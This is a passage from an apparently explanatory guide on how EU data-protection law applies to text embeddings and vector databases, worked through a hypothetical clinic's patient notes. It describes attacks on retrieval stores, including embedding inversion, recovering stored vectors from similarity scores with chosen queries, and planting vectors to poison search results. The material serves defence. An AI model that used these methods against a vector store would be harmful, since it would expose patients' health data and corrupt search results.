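Anyone who has a note and can query the embedding model can compute the note's vector, so they can't learn anything from the vector that they couldn't learn from the note. If the notes would be anonymous in research group C's hands, their vectors would be too, provided that the clinic attached no identifying record numbers. C could then skip the inversion tests.

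The shortcut doesn't work in reverse. If the notes would be personal data for C, the vectors might still be anonymous, because embedding may have lost the details that identify people. Someone would have to show that, however. The shortcut also fails if C can't use the model. For instance, a private model trained to recognise authors might produce vectors that reveal who wrote a text, even if C couldn't tell from the text alone.

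### When a searchable store exposes more than the text

The opposite worry is that holding embeddings to the same duties as their source text is too lenient, because a searchable store makes scattered facts easier to find and link. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine's processing of personal data is additional to that of the websites it indexes. Searching for a person's name gives the user a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise have been very hard to assemble.

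A receptionist who wanted to know which patients were pregnant once had to search the notes for one word after another. With search by meaning, she can type "pregnant" and get a ranked list that includes notes that mention "twelve-week scan" or "sick every morning". She could do the same for addiction or domestic violence, then look for her neighbours in the results. If a second clinic used the same embedding model, someone with both sets of vectors could look for the same patients in each without reading the notes.

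The vectors add almost nothing for a thief who already has the notes, because he could easily embed the notes himself. The extra danger comes mainly from people who are allowed to use the search tool but could not easily have read or copied the whole collection. The remedy is to control the tool, for instance by limiting who can search and recording their searches. An impact assessment that covered only the notes and the vectors would miss this risk, so in this respect the clinic may need stricter precautions for the searchable store than it had for the text.

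### Three policies for the clinic's vectors

A regulator, or an organisation writing its own rules, could presume that vectors are equivalent to text, presume this unless a documented test shows otherwise, or assess each holder case by case. The EDPB's consultation on its anonymisation draft closed on 30 October 2026. The EDPB had already gathered views on similar questions at an online event with 115 participants, 61 of them from companies and business associations. Its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) summarises the participants' positions without naming who held them.

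Presuming equivalence is the simplest policy, and the closest to what Morris and colleagues recommend. The Bavarian commissioner's statement that vectors "regularly" remain personal data is close to this policy. Some participants at the event thought that pseudonymised data would be anonymous for a recipient only in extremely rare cases. A controller can already adopt this policy by choosing the EDPB's simplified approach, which ignores differences between holders. But the EDPB stresses that this approach is not an alternative legal standard, and that others can't use it to prove that a controller's data is personal. An authority therefore couldn't penalise C merely because someone, somewhere, could invert its vectors.

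The case-by-case policy follows the CJEU most closely. digidata's second article, *Anonymisation After SRB*, defends it as a way of asking who can realistically identify whom, and by what means. *Anonymous to whom?*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls it good news for organisations that send data to independent recipients. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, was similarly cautious about general rules in a letter on the search data that Google's parent company must share with rivals. Talus described the EDPB's comments on how to anonymise that data as "highly contextual" and said the same measures might not be enough elsewhere.

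Its drawback, participants at the event warned, is that assessing each holder would be very burdensome, especially for small organisations. A clinic's manager may also never have heard of embedding inversion, and would then conclude that C can't identify anyone.

Several participants supported a rebuttable presumption that data is personal for the recipient "unless anonymity is proven and documented", particularly when the controller can't easily find out what the recipient can do, as with large cloud and AI providers. Others objected that a controller can't be expected to know the abilities of everyone further down the chain. The EDPB's suggestion to start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if necessary would lead to much the same procedure as this presumption. The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that led the drafting, calls anonymisation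 a valuable tool for research when properly applied. That view is easier to reconcile with a presumption that C can rebut than with an absolute one.

The table compares the policies for two versions of the vectors that the clinic might give to C. In the second version, the clinic has removed the names and unusual details, and C is abroad with no access to local health records.

| Policy | Names left in | Names removed, C abroad | Most likely mistake | Who pays for the mistake |
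|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume equivalence | Personal | Personal | Treating anonymous data as personal | C, and patients who would have benefited from its research |
| Assess each holder | Personal, if the assessor knows about inversion | Probably anonymous | Overlooking something C can do | The clinic's patients |
| Presume equivalence unless a test rebuts it | Personal | Anonymous if the test succeeds | Relying on a test with weak attacks | The clinic's patients |

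Stalla-Bourdillon describes the EU's approach to anonymisation as a balance between covering too much and covering too little. For the clinic, the two mistakes are unlikely to cost the same. Let p be the probability that the vectors are personal data for C, D the cost of treating anonymous vectors as personal, and L the loss from treating personal vectors as anonymous. Caution costs (1 − p)D on average, and assuming anonymity costs pL. Caution is therefore cheaper when

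p > D / (D + L)

Suppose unnecessary caution would cost a clinic €10,000 in legal work and delay, and wrongly claiming that its vectors are anonymous would cost €1 million in harm to patients, compensation and fines. The clinic should then be cautious if there is more than about a 1% chance that the vectors are personal data. The chance is far higher than that for vectors of notes that contain names, but may well be lower for vectors of a manufacturer's product manuals.

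These sums are invented, but a wrong claim of anonymity can be expensive. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over patient data that it had wrongly treated as anonymous. A clinic would presumably face a much smaller fine. However, a blanket rule could delay hundreds of useful studies, which is the main reason to let C rebut the presumption.

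For short texts about people, the rebuttable presumption is the best of the three policies. It also addresses much of the complaint about small organisations, because a clinic that treats its vectors as personal data would have to pay for testing only if it wanted an exemption. For texts that clearly concern nobody, such as the product manuals, a short written explanation should be enough.

Large companies could afford such tests more easily than small ones. Participants at the event suggested making certification and codes of conduct more accessible, which might let small organisations share the cost. Purtova warned about certificates that merely look like compliance, and a certificate that embeddings in general are anonymous would be worthless for that reason. A useful certificate would cover a particular embedding model, type of text and kind of recipient, list the attacks the testers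 tried, and have an expiry date. Some participants proposed reassessing data every two or three years, but inversion attacks have improved quickly enough that one year would be safer.

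## Setting up a hosted embedding or vector database service

The clinic plans to rent its embedding model from provider A and its database from host B. Both companies would handle personal data on its behalf, so the clinic has to decide what data each receives, under what contract and with which technical limits. It should start by mapping the data each company will handle, because the contracts have to describe it.

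### Mapping what leaves the clinic

Someone at the clinic can follow one note and one search from the receptionist's screen to every place where a copy might remain.

| What leaves | Who receives it | Copies that are easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Notes sent for embedding | A | A's abuse-monitoring records, failed requests saved for a retry |
| The words of each search | A | The clinic's search log, a cache of frequent searches |
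| Vectors and record numbers | B | Backups, exports, a developer's test database |
| Metadata | B | The full text of the note, if the upload method copies it |
| The vector of each search | B | B's request logs |

FINOS, an open-source body for the financial industry, has a risk framework whose entry *Information Leaked to Vector Store* lists prompt logs and caches alongside embeddings as places where data can leak. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) summarises a similar warning from experts commissioned by the EDPB, who say that personal data can end up in log files by accident and can reach other companies without the operator knowing how long they keep it.

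Logs of search vectors are a particular risk because short texts are the easiest to recover from their vectors, and a search such as "Varga knee surgery" is much shorter than a note. Someone with B's request log could therefore learn whom the staff were looking up, even if B had deleted the notes' vectors long ago.

To test the map, the clinic can add a note about an invented patient with an unusual name, search for her, and then look for the name in B's records, the server logs, the error reports and any monitoring service. If the name appears anywhere unexpected, the map is missing a data flow.

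The map also shows what the clinic could stop sending. The Datenschutzkonferenz tells operators to remove or anonymise unneeded personal data before splitting documents into chunks. If the clinic redacts patients' names but a semantic search for "Varga" still brings her notes to the top, the text it embeds probably still contains some names.

The Datenschutzkonferenz would also have the clinic check whether embedding the notes still serves the purpose it collected them for, since embedding makes a new kind of search possible. Finding a note to arrange an appointment should pass that check, but listing patients who might buy a private knee scan probably would not.

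### Deciding whether to rent

With 50,000 notes, the clinic hardly needs a database host. Its vectors take up 300 megabytes, and an ordinary laptop can compare a search with all of them in about a hundredth of a second. The clinic can also run a small embedding model such as GTR-base on its own hardware, so that neither the notes nor the searches go to A. The Datenschutzkonferenz similarly says that running a language model locally can keep personal data away from online providers.

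For the local model, the Datenschutzkonferenz advises choosing one trained on the language of the documents, because a poor match makes the search return less relevant passages. At the clinic, for example, a search for "pregnant" could miss the note about a twelve-week scan.

Renting makes more sense for a group of hospitals with millions of records, or for a clinic with nobody to look after a server. Managed services reduce maintenance and come with mature encryption, identity checks and monitoring, according to TechTarget, but they make the customer dependent on the provider. A neglected server in the clinic's back office could easily be less safe than B, so the clinic should probably rent if nobody there can name the person who installs security updates.

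The clinic can also rent only one of the two services. All readable text stays in the building if the clinic embeds locally, rents only the database, and keeps text out of the metadata. If it rents only the embedding model, A still receives every note.

### Roles and the contract

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with each processor. The contract must set out the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of personal data and the groups of people concerned. The processor must act only on the clinic's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, help the clinic meet its own duties, delete or return the data at the end, and allow audits.

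If B's standard contract protects "customer personal data" and B regards vectors as technical data, the promises about security and deletion may not cover the only thing B stores. The clinic should have the contract name the vectors, the search vectors and the metadata as health data, and forbid B to invert the vectors or train models on them. If B refused to name them as health data, that would suggest that B doesn't protect them as personal data.

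The labels that AI companies use for themselves do not determine who is responsible. EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), written for the EU's own institutions, points out that "provider", "developer" and "deployer" do not correspond to controller and processor. A would be a controller if it used the notes to improve its own products, even if the contract called it a processor. It is less clear whether retention to detect abuse would also make A a controller, so the contract should state whose purpose the retention serves.

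The EDPS also advises institutions to ask vendors for the documents they need to verify compliance. The BayLfD says a public body will regularly need information from the supplier of the embedding model just to identify all the processing steps, and may need a contractual right to the supplier's help. Medical secrecy rules can require more terms. German criminal law, for example, requires doctors to bind outside service providers to secrecy.

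### Subprocessors, regions and transfers

B needs the clinic's written authorisation before passing data to another company. If the authorisation is general, B must tell the clinic about planned changes to which companies it uses and let the clinic object. B must also impose the same data-protection duties on the other company, and remains liable to the clinic if that company fails to meet them.

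A single setting can add a subprocessor. Suppose B offers to embed text for its customers, as Pinecone does with an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. A developer who turns this on sends readable notes to two more companies, neither of which is on the clinic's map. The clinic can catch this by comparing B's current list of subprocessors with the map after every change to the software.

After choosing a storage region in the EU, the clinic still has to ask where each company computes the vectors, keeps its backups and logs, and employs its support staff. Under the EDPB's guidance, letting a separate company outside the EU view the data remotely is also a transfer, even if the data stays on a server in Frankfurt.

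A transfer needs a basis in Chapter V of the GDPR. The simplest is a decision by the Commission that the destination protects personal data adequately. The 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined its framework, so the clinic would have to check that the company is on the list, and also that the decision is still in force. Otherwise it would normally use the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether the destination's law would undermine them. These rules apply to the vectors as well as the notes, because both are personal data for the clinic. If the transfer assessment mentions only "documents", the clinic has probably left out B.

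### What providers keep and what they train on

A's retention period matters most when the clinic sends all 50,000 notes at once. OpenAI may keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it, according to a July 2026 copy of its terms on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The terms allow exceptions for certain services. Under these terms, A could hold every note and its vector for a month each time the clinic embedded the collection.

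In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. It also says it trains on enterprise customers' data only if they opt in. Customers need approval for zero data retention, and approval alone does not ensure that every project uses it. In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation let an approved customer apply the control to the whole organisation or choose a setting for each project, including "None". A developer could therefore create a project with ordinary retention inside an organisation that had zero retention everywhere else.

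OpenAI's documentation also lists what each service stores between requests. Services eligible for zero data retention store no customer content between requests. A hosted vector store has to keep its contents to work, so zero data retention can't simply extend to notes the clinic uploads to one.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* deals with training and retention separately. The service terms restrict training on customers' data, but the clinic would still need to know how long Google kept the notes. According to MongoDB's *Manage Data Collection for Model Training*, by contrast, MongoDB can collect what customers send to its embedding interface and use it to improve its Voyage AI models. Customers control this through a setting for their organisation.

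| Service | Inputs and embeddings it keeps | Use for training | What the clinic should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, embedding interface (June to August 2026) | Up to 30 days by default, none after processing under zero retention | Only if an enterprise customer opts in | Approval, and the setting of each project |
| Google Cloud (August 2026) | Depends on whether zero retention applies | Restricted by the service terms | Whether both promises cover the embedding model |
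| MongoDB, embedding interface (August 2026) | May collect inputs for training | Possible, depending on the setting | The setting before the first upload, and a written retention period |
| OpenAI, hosted vector store | Contents stay while the store exists | Only if an enterprise customer opts in | Who can create a store, and when it expires |
| Pinecone, vector database | Vectors, IDs and metadata, including the full text with one upload method | To be settled in the contract | The upload method, the metadata, backups and logs |

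For health data, the training setting can affect whether the clinic may use the service. The Datenschutzkonferenz accepts that such systems may process health data if they meet the legal requirements, partly because the data stays in the documents and the database, where the operator can control access. That reason no longer holds if someone trains the model on the data.

A wrong retention or training setting has no effect on the search results, so nobody will notice it in daily use. The clinic should save dated copies of the terms and the settings pages and compare them with the live versions every few months.

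### Databases that anyone could open

The documented leaks from vector databases did not depend on embedding inversion. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) searched for internet-accessible servers running Chroma, a free vector database. Of the 1,170 it found, 406 returned data to anyone who queried them. Most of these held little more than experiments, but one contained an online service's customer-support chats, and another leaked personal information about people who make designs for Canva. Chroma did not require a login unless the operator turned that setting on.

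Orca Security found, on several platforms, open databases containing diagnoses, health-insurance details, national ID numbers and passwords. In one case, its researchers used login details from stored support tickets to enter customers' accounts on another company's platform. The leaks were so damaging because the databases held the original text next to the vectors. Orca doesn't report how many databases it found or examined, so its findings don't establish how common such leaks are.

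Requiring a login may not be enough to protect a server either. HiddenLayer, another security company, disclosed a flaw in Chroma's Python server in May 2026. The server could load an embedding model chosen by a visitor before checking whether the visitor had permission, which let an unauthorized visitor take control of the machine. The flaw was present from version 1.0.0 and unpatched in version 1.5.8, and 73% of the exposed servers that HiddenLayer found ran version 1.0.0 or later.

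The clinic should require a login, keep the database off the public internet and install updates promptly. Someone outside the clinic's network can test access in a minute by trying to connect without a password, and the connection should fail. The clinic should also test any trial copies developers have made, because a missing login is most likely to go unnoticed there.

### OWASP's list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, included vectors in its 2025 list of the ten main risks of applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, embedding inversion, planted data and unwanted changes in a chatbot's behaviour. It recommends access controls that separate groups of users, checks on data sources, reviews when an operator combines datasets,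 and search logs that nobody can alter.

These measures limit who can access the vectors and what goes into the store, which is a sensible priority given how the known leaks happened. None of them makes a vector harder to invert, and they do little to reduce the risk from B itself, since B has to hold the vectors to provide the service.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. The entry moved from eighth to ninth place with its scope unchanged, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Leaving a database unsecured is not a software flaw, so those records may well undercount the resulting leaks, and ninth place is no reason for the clinic to delay the work.

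### Separate rights to search, read and write

A receptionist needs to search the notes but has no reason to download 50,000 vectors. The clinic should keep B's access keys on its own server and give staff a search page that shows only notes they are allowed to read. The server can use one key for searching and another for adding records, and reserve permission to export vectors for backups and migrations. If B offers only one kind of key, anyone who steals the search key can copy the whole store.

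Vector databases commonly leave the vectors out of search results unless the request asks for them. This protects nothing if the same key can ask. Even a key that can never fetch a vector may reveal one through the similarity scores. Suppose q is the vector of a search, e is the stored vector and both have length 1. The score s is then

q · e = s

An attacker who chooses q and sees s has one equation for the 1,536 unknown entries of e. After 1,536 suitably different searches, the attacker can solve for all of them. If B accepts ready-made vectors, the attacker can read each entry directly, because a search vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else returns the matching entry of e as its score. The attacker only needs the record to appear in the results each time, and a filter on the record number can ensure that.

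Rounding the scores to two decimal places would not help much. It adds a typical error of about 0.003 to each entry, well below the noise of 0.01 that a denoising attack has largely overcome. The clinic's search page should therefore show notes without scores and accept only typed text. The server should limit the number of searches per account and raise an alert if, for example, a receptionist's account runs 1,536 searches in an afternoon.

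The right to add records needs just as much care, as Li, Zhou and colleagues show in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026). The centre of a cluster of stored vectors is usually almost empty, and a vector placed there is close to many searches. When attackers added about 1% more vectors at the centres of clusters, the planted vectors appeared in roughly 80% of top-ten results, compared with about 30% when they were all placed at the centre of the whole store. An attacker who had exported a tenth of the vectors got more than half the effect of a full export, and another version of the attack used public search questions instead of exported vectors.

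In the clinic's store, 1% is 500 vectors. Because the notes stay on the clinic's machines, planted vectors could not show a receptionist false text. Searches that matched them would return record numbers with no corresponding note, so the results would be partly empty. If the attacker reused real record numbers, the wrong patients' notes would keep appearing. The clinic can check for both problems by comparing B's record numbers with its own list and re-embedding a sample of notes to see whether the vectors still match. If B stored the text as well, the attacker could add false text, and staff might act on it.

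### Keeping groups apart

B serves many customers, and the clinic itself may have groups that should not see each other's notes, such as reception and addiction counselling. The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends separating such groups in both the vector database and the source documents, and using roles to control who can access each part. It advises checking this separation while preparing the documents, because a file that mixes two groups' material may have to be split.

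The least secure arrangement is to store everyone's vectors in one collection and filter each search. Forgetting the filter even once exposes every group's records. Separate partitions within the database are safer if each key gives access to only one, and separate databases are safer still. TechTarget notes that giving each application its own database creates more to run and can make security practices inconsistent. For two groups in one clinic, separate databases are manageable.

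The clinic can test the separation by adding an invented note to the counselling records and searching for its exact words from a reception account. It should then search for a paraphrase from the same account. Neither search should return the note. This test would catch a failure OWASP describes, in which one group's search retrieves another group's embeddings from a shared database.

### What encryption at rest does

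B will probably advertise that it encrypts data "at rest", meaning on its disks. This protects the vectors if someone steals a disk or a backup without the encryption key. But to answer a search, B has to measure how similar the search vector is to the stored ones, and ordinary encryption hides that similarity. B's software therefore decrypts the vectors before comparing them, and at that point an intruder who has taken over the server, or an employee with sufficient access, can read them. Someone with a stolen access key doesn't need to break the encryption, because B decrypts the data for anyone with a valid key.

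Some hosts let customers hold the encryption key in a separate key service. B then has to ask that service to unlock the data, so the clinic can see when B uses the key and can withdraw B's access to it. The clinic might do this if it has a dispute with B or suspects a break-in, but withdrawing access doesn't affect copies that someone has already made. B can still read the vectors while a search is running. If the clinic never let B use the key, B couldn't search the 300 megabytes of data it stores, and the clinic would have to download the data and search it itself.

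The same limit affects transfers outside the EU. In its 2021 recommendations, the EDPB could not identify a technical measure that would effectively protect data when a cloud company needs it unencrypted in a country where the authorities' powers of access go too far. Searching encrypted vectors, which Mu and colleagues include among the defences in their survey, avoids the problem in principle but is much slower than ordinary search.

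### Precautions for notes and for vectors

| Precaution | For the notes | For the vectors | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, private network, prompt updates | On every system that stores them | The same, including test copies | Unchanged |
| Region and transfer rules | Cover storage, computing, backups and support | The same | Unchanged |
| Encryption at rest and in transit | Protects stolen disks and intercepted traffic | The same, with no protection against a host that runs searches | Unchanged |
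| Processor contract | Names the notes as health data | Also names vectors, search vectors and metadata, and forbids inversion | Needs adapting |
| Retention and training settings | Cover the notes that A receives | Also cover the vectors A returns and B's request logs | Needs adapting |
| Removing unneeded details | Possible at any time | Only before embedding | Needs adapting |
| Access rights | To read or change a note | To search, export and add records, each with its own key | Needs adapting |
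| Separating groups | Test by trying to open a file | Test by searching for an invented note, in its own words and in a paraphrase | Needs adapting |
| Keeping text out of the database | Does not arise | Random record numbers only, with no text or names in the metadata | New |
| Hiding vectors and scores | Does not arise | Search page shows notes only, with a limit on searches | New |
| Checking for planted vectors | Does not arise | Compare record numbers with the clinic's list and re-embed a sample | New |

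## Answering access and erasure requests and handling leaks

Suppose Ines Varga asks the clinic for a copy of everything it holds about her, then asks it to correct one note and delete the rest. Her GDPR rights cover the vectors as well as the notes, because both are personal data for the clinic. The clinic has one month to answer each request, or up to three if it is complex.

### Finding every vector made from her notes

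The clinic has to start from Ms Varga's notes to find her vectors, because nobody can recognise them from the numbers alone. Its list matches each note to a record number, which host B can use to fetch the vector. The list is more useful if it also shows the patient, the version of the note, the embedding model and everyone who received a copy. For longer documents, it should also show which chunk each vector came from.

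A search for her patient number will miss some records that mention her. Her daughter's appointment note may say "call Ines Varga to confirm", and the vector of that note relates to both of them. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), a controller must search all its systems, including records about other people that are likely to mention the person asking. A keyword search for her name and its common misspellings will find most of these notes. A search by meaning may find a few more, but it returns results even when none are about her, so staff have to read each one.

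Ms Varga can also ask who has received her data. The EDPB expects the clinic to name the actual recipients unless she is content with categories. So the clinic could not just answer "technology suppliers and researchers" if it knows that it used A and B and gave a copy to group C.

Authorities disagree about whether access requests cover backups. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Should back-up data be considered as part of an access request?* excludes them because they only duplicate live data. The EDPB wants the controller to provide data from a backup, where technically feasible, if it differs from the live data. B's backup differs if it still holds a vector that the clinic deleted last week. The clinic should at least tell Ms Varga that the backup copy exists and when it will expire.

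### Whether a list of numbers is an intelligible copy

The leading case on copies is the CJEU's *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023). A man asked CRIF, a credit-information company, for copies of emails and database extracts containing his data, but CRIF sent him a summary list. The CJEU held that he was entitled to a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all his personal data. This includes information a company generates by processing other data, such as an assessment of his creditworthiness. He could obtain extracts or whole documents only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and the company also had to consider the rights of other people.

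Sending Ms Varga 1,536 numbers per note would be faithful but not intelligible. The CJEU said that context is essential when personal data has been generated from other data. The clinic should therefore send each note and explain that it computed a vector from the note, which model it used, what the vector is for and who has a copy. It can't explain the individual numbers because, as the Datenschutzkonferenz acknowledges, nobody can establish exactly what an embedding means.

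It is less clear whether the clinic must also send the vectors. Ms Varga can learn nothing from them that is not in the note, but the judgment covers "all" her data, including the results of processing. No court has applied it to embeddings. The clinic can avoid the argument with little effort by including the vectors in a separate file, as long as it sends that file as securely as it would send the notes.

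The clinic should withhold the vector only when disclosing the full note would harm someone else. If a note contains a confidential remark from a neighbour, for example, the clinic can black out the remark and send the rest, as the EDPB recommends. But it can't black out part of a vector, and a new vector made from the edited note would not be a copy of the stored one. The clinic should tell Ms Varga why it is withholding the stored vector.

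### If only the vectors remain

Suppose the clinic deleted her oldest notes when their retention period ended but forgot to delete the vectors at B. If the list still connects those vectors to her, they are part of her data and the clinic has to disclose them. The clinic does not have to produce the deleted notes, because the EDPB accepts that a controller can't provide data it has deleted.

The clinic should tell Ms Varga that the notes are gone, that someone might still recover much of their text from the vectors, and that it will delete the vectors once it has answered her. The vectors no longer serve any purpose, because a search that finds them has no note to fetch. The clinic should not delete them first to avoid the question, since the EDPB judges a request by the data the controller held when the request arrived. Ms Varga could argue that the clinic should invert the vectors, since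 that might be the only way to make them intelligible. But a reconstruction might replace "knee" with "shoulder", and the clinic would then have created false health data about her.

If the clinic has deleted the list as well, it may not know which vectors are hers. It then has to tell her that, and she can provide more information. An old text message that repeats the note word for word would be ideal, because the clinic could embed it and look for an exact match. Her name alone would produce only uncertain matches, and disclosing one might expose another patient's data.

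### Correcting a note

Suppose a receptionist typed another patient's question about methadone into Ms Varga's note. The clinic corrects the text, but the vector at B still represents the old version. A search for "addiction" will still bring up her record and display the corrected note, which doesn't mention addiction. Staff may take this for a harmless search error or wonder what information the system holds about her.

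The clinic can't edit the old vector, so it has to replace it with one made from the corrected note. The new vector must come from the same model as the rest of the store, because vectors from different models can't be meaningfully compared. If the provider has retired that model, correcting one note could mean embedding all 50,000 notes again, though that would cost only a few cents.

Rules on medical records may require the clinic to keep the earlier wording in the note's history, but that wording does not need a searchable vector. Staff can check the correction by searching for the old sentence and confirming that Ms Varga's record no longer comes first. The clinic should also tell group C about the change, because Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to inform recipients of corrections and erasures unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

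### Erasing the vector but keeping the note

Ms Varga has moved to another town and wants the clinic to delete her data. Article 17 gives her that right if, for example, the clinic no longer needs the data for its original purpose or has used it unlawfully. The clinic can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, and laws on medical records commonly require clinics to keep them for years.

Such a law may protect the note but not its vector. The clinic made the vector so that receptionists could search current appointments, and doesn't need it to comply with a duty to keep medical records. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which covers a survey of 764 controllers by 32 authorities, describes one controller that applied its longest retention period to all its processing. A clinic that kept every vector for as long as the medical record would make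 the same mistake.

The clinic also can't erase a vector by deleting her name from the list. Several authorities in the survey found controllers masking or pseudonymising data they should have deleted, which the EDPB says does not meet the GDPR's requirements. Removing the link would leave the vector as easy to invert as before and make it harder for the clinic to find. The clinic should remove the link only after it has dealt with every copy.

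| Copy | What the clinic does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in B's live index | Deletes it by record number | B may only mark it as deleted |
| Backups | Lets them expire and repeats the deletion after any restore | A restored backup brings the vector back |
| Caches and search logs | Clears them or sets a short expiry | A search for her name remains in a log |
| Requests that A retains | Checks when A deletes them | A has a new copy each time the clinic embeds the note |
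| Developers' test databases | Deletes the record in each one | Nobody knows that the database exists |
| Group C's dataset | Tells C which row to remove | C's copy has no record numbers |

Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may be unwise, because an organisation needs an intact copy after an attack. It expects the organisation to record erasure requests and reapply them to any system restored from a backup. For the clinic, a list of deleted record numbers, without names, is enough. How quickly a backup copy must be deleted remains unsettled, and the EDPB is considering guidance on this.

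Group C's copy is harder to handle because the clinic removed the record numbers. If the clinic keeps a private list of which row in C's file came from which note, it only has to send C the number of the row to delete. This is better than sending Ms Varga's original vector to C and asking it to delete the matching row. If the clinic had added noise to C's copy, sending the original would give C the clean vector that the noise was meant to hide. As a controller, C may refuse if deletion would seriously impair its research, but losing one vector out of 50,000 is unlikely to do that.

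### What a database does when it deletes a vector

In 2025 guidance, the Datenschutzkonferenz described personal data as easier to erase from a vector database than from a language model. Each entry in a vector database has its own address, so an operator can delete one person's data and use ordinary procedures for data whose retention period has ended. Nobody can reliably remove one person's data from a language model. The comparison is fair, but the guidance does not cover what happens on the disk after a deletion.

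Many vector databases use an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), a graph that links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one vector and repeatedly follows the link that leads closest to the query, so it doesn't have to compare the query with every record. Removing a vector can break paths that searches use, and repairing them takes time. Many systems therefore only mark the vector as deleted, which keeps it out of the results but leaves it in the graph, where searches still pass through it.

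In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tested what remains in storage after vectors are deleted. They embedded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts of up to 512 characters with GTR-base, stored the vectors in three systems and deleted 500 from each. They then examined the stored data directly, bypassing the normal interface, as someone with a stolen disk or backup could.

In Chroma, they recovered all 500 vectors almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.999 to the originals. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so every vector stayed. They could not read Weaviate's files, so they inferred that its vectors remained because the data on disk grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This is much weaker evidence.

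They then ran Vec2Text on the recovered vectors and scored the output by ROUGE-L, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Vectors from Chroma | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Marked as deleted | 0.207 |
| Marked as deleted, with a secret rotation | 0.073 |
| The same, after reversing the rotation | 0.215 |
| Encrypted, with the key destroyed | 0.000 |

The score of 0.207 should be compared with 0.073 rather than with zero. In another test, Vec2Text also scored 0.073 on vectors that noise had completely destroyed, because fluent text shares a few words with almost any passage. The rotation therefore worked well against someone who did not know it. Reversing it returned the score to its starting level, so a rotation gives no protection if the thief finds the secret on the same server.

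The results on patient data varied more. Vec2Text recovered 65% of first names, 50% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses from 1,000 computer-generated clinical records. On 100 real intensive-care records, its ROUGE-L score was below 0.01. Chakraborttii and colleagues attribute the low score to the attack model having been trained on text unlike medical shorthand. Training it on medical text and searching more widely raised the score to 0.232 on the records they kept for that test.

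The similarity of 0.999 matters more to the clinic than these scores because it means that a vector marked as deleted is as easy to invert as a live one. The recovery rates from earlier experiments therefore apply to deleted vectors too. The German authorities are right that the clinic can find and delete Ms Varga's entry, but a successful delete command does not prove that her vector has left the disk.

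### Destroying a key instead of a vector

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose giving each user an encryption key. When the user asks for erasure, the system encrypts that user's vectors, destroys the key and issues a signed record of the event. Encrypting 500 vectors took 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from them.

The method encrypts the vectors only at the moment of deletion, so copies made before the request, such as last month's backup, still contain them in usable form. This makes the study's comparison with rebuilding the index uneven. The study gives rebuilding a score of 0.207, the same as no protection, because it assumes a thief copied the files beforehand, but destroying the key would also fail against such a thief.

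A program that can replace a stored vector with encrypted data could instead overwrite it with random numbers, which requires no key. Some controllers in the EDPB's survey already do something similar in their backups. Encryption has an advantage if the system encrypts each patient's vectors before writing them to disk, because destroying the key then makes every backup of them unreadable. This works only if the key is not in the same backups and the system erases it properly. The researchers found that an ordinary delete command in SQLite, a common database program, can leave the key recoverable.

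The encrypted vectors also stay in the index as meaningless points. In the test, the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4%, so the operator still has to clean up the index from time to time. The signed record shows that the software reported destroying a key, but it doesn't show that this was the only copy.

The study did not test Pinecone or Qdrant, or measure how long deleted vectors remain before a system's routine clean-up. The clinic should therefore ask B whether deletion removes the vector or only marks it as deleted, when the clean-up runs, and how long backups last. If the clinic hosts its own database, it can build a new index from the live vectors every month and delete the old files. This is a small job with only 300 megabytes of data. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and a dated record of each rebuild would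 help with that.

### When a leak requires notice

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to its data-protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches, but the current rules still apply.

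A controller does not have to notify individuals if encryption or a similar measure makes the data unintelligible to a thief. Embedding does not qualify, because it uses no secret key. If someone stole an encrypted disk from B but not its key, the clinic could probably rely on this exception.

The risk depends on what the vectors represent. A manufacturer would normally not need to report the theft of vectors made from its product manuals, because the data is not personal. If the clinic had removed names and unusual details from its notes before embedding them, it might report the theft to the authority but conclude that the risk to patients was not high. Long psychiatric reports embedded whole would still call for caution, since revealing even a report's topic can harm a patient.

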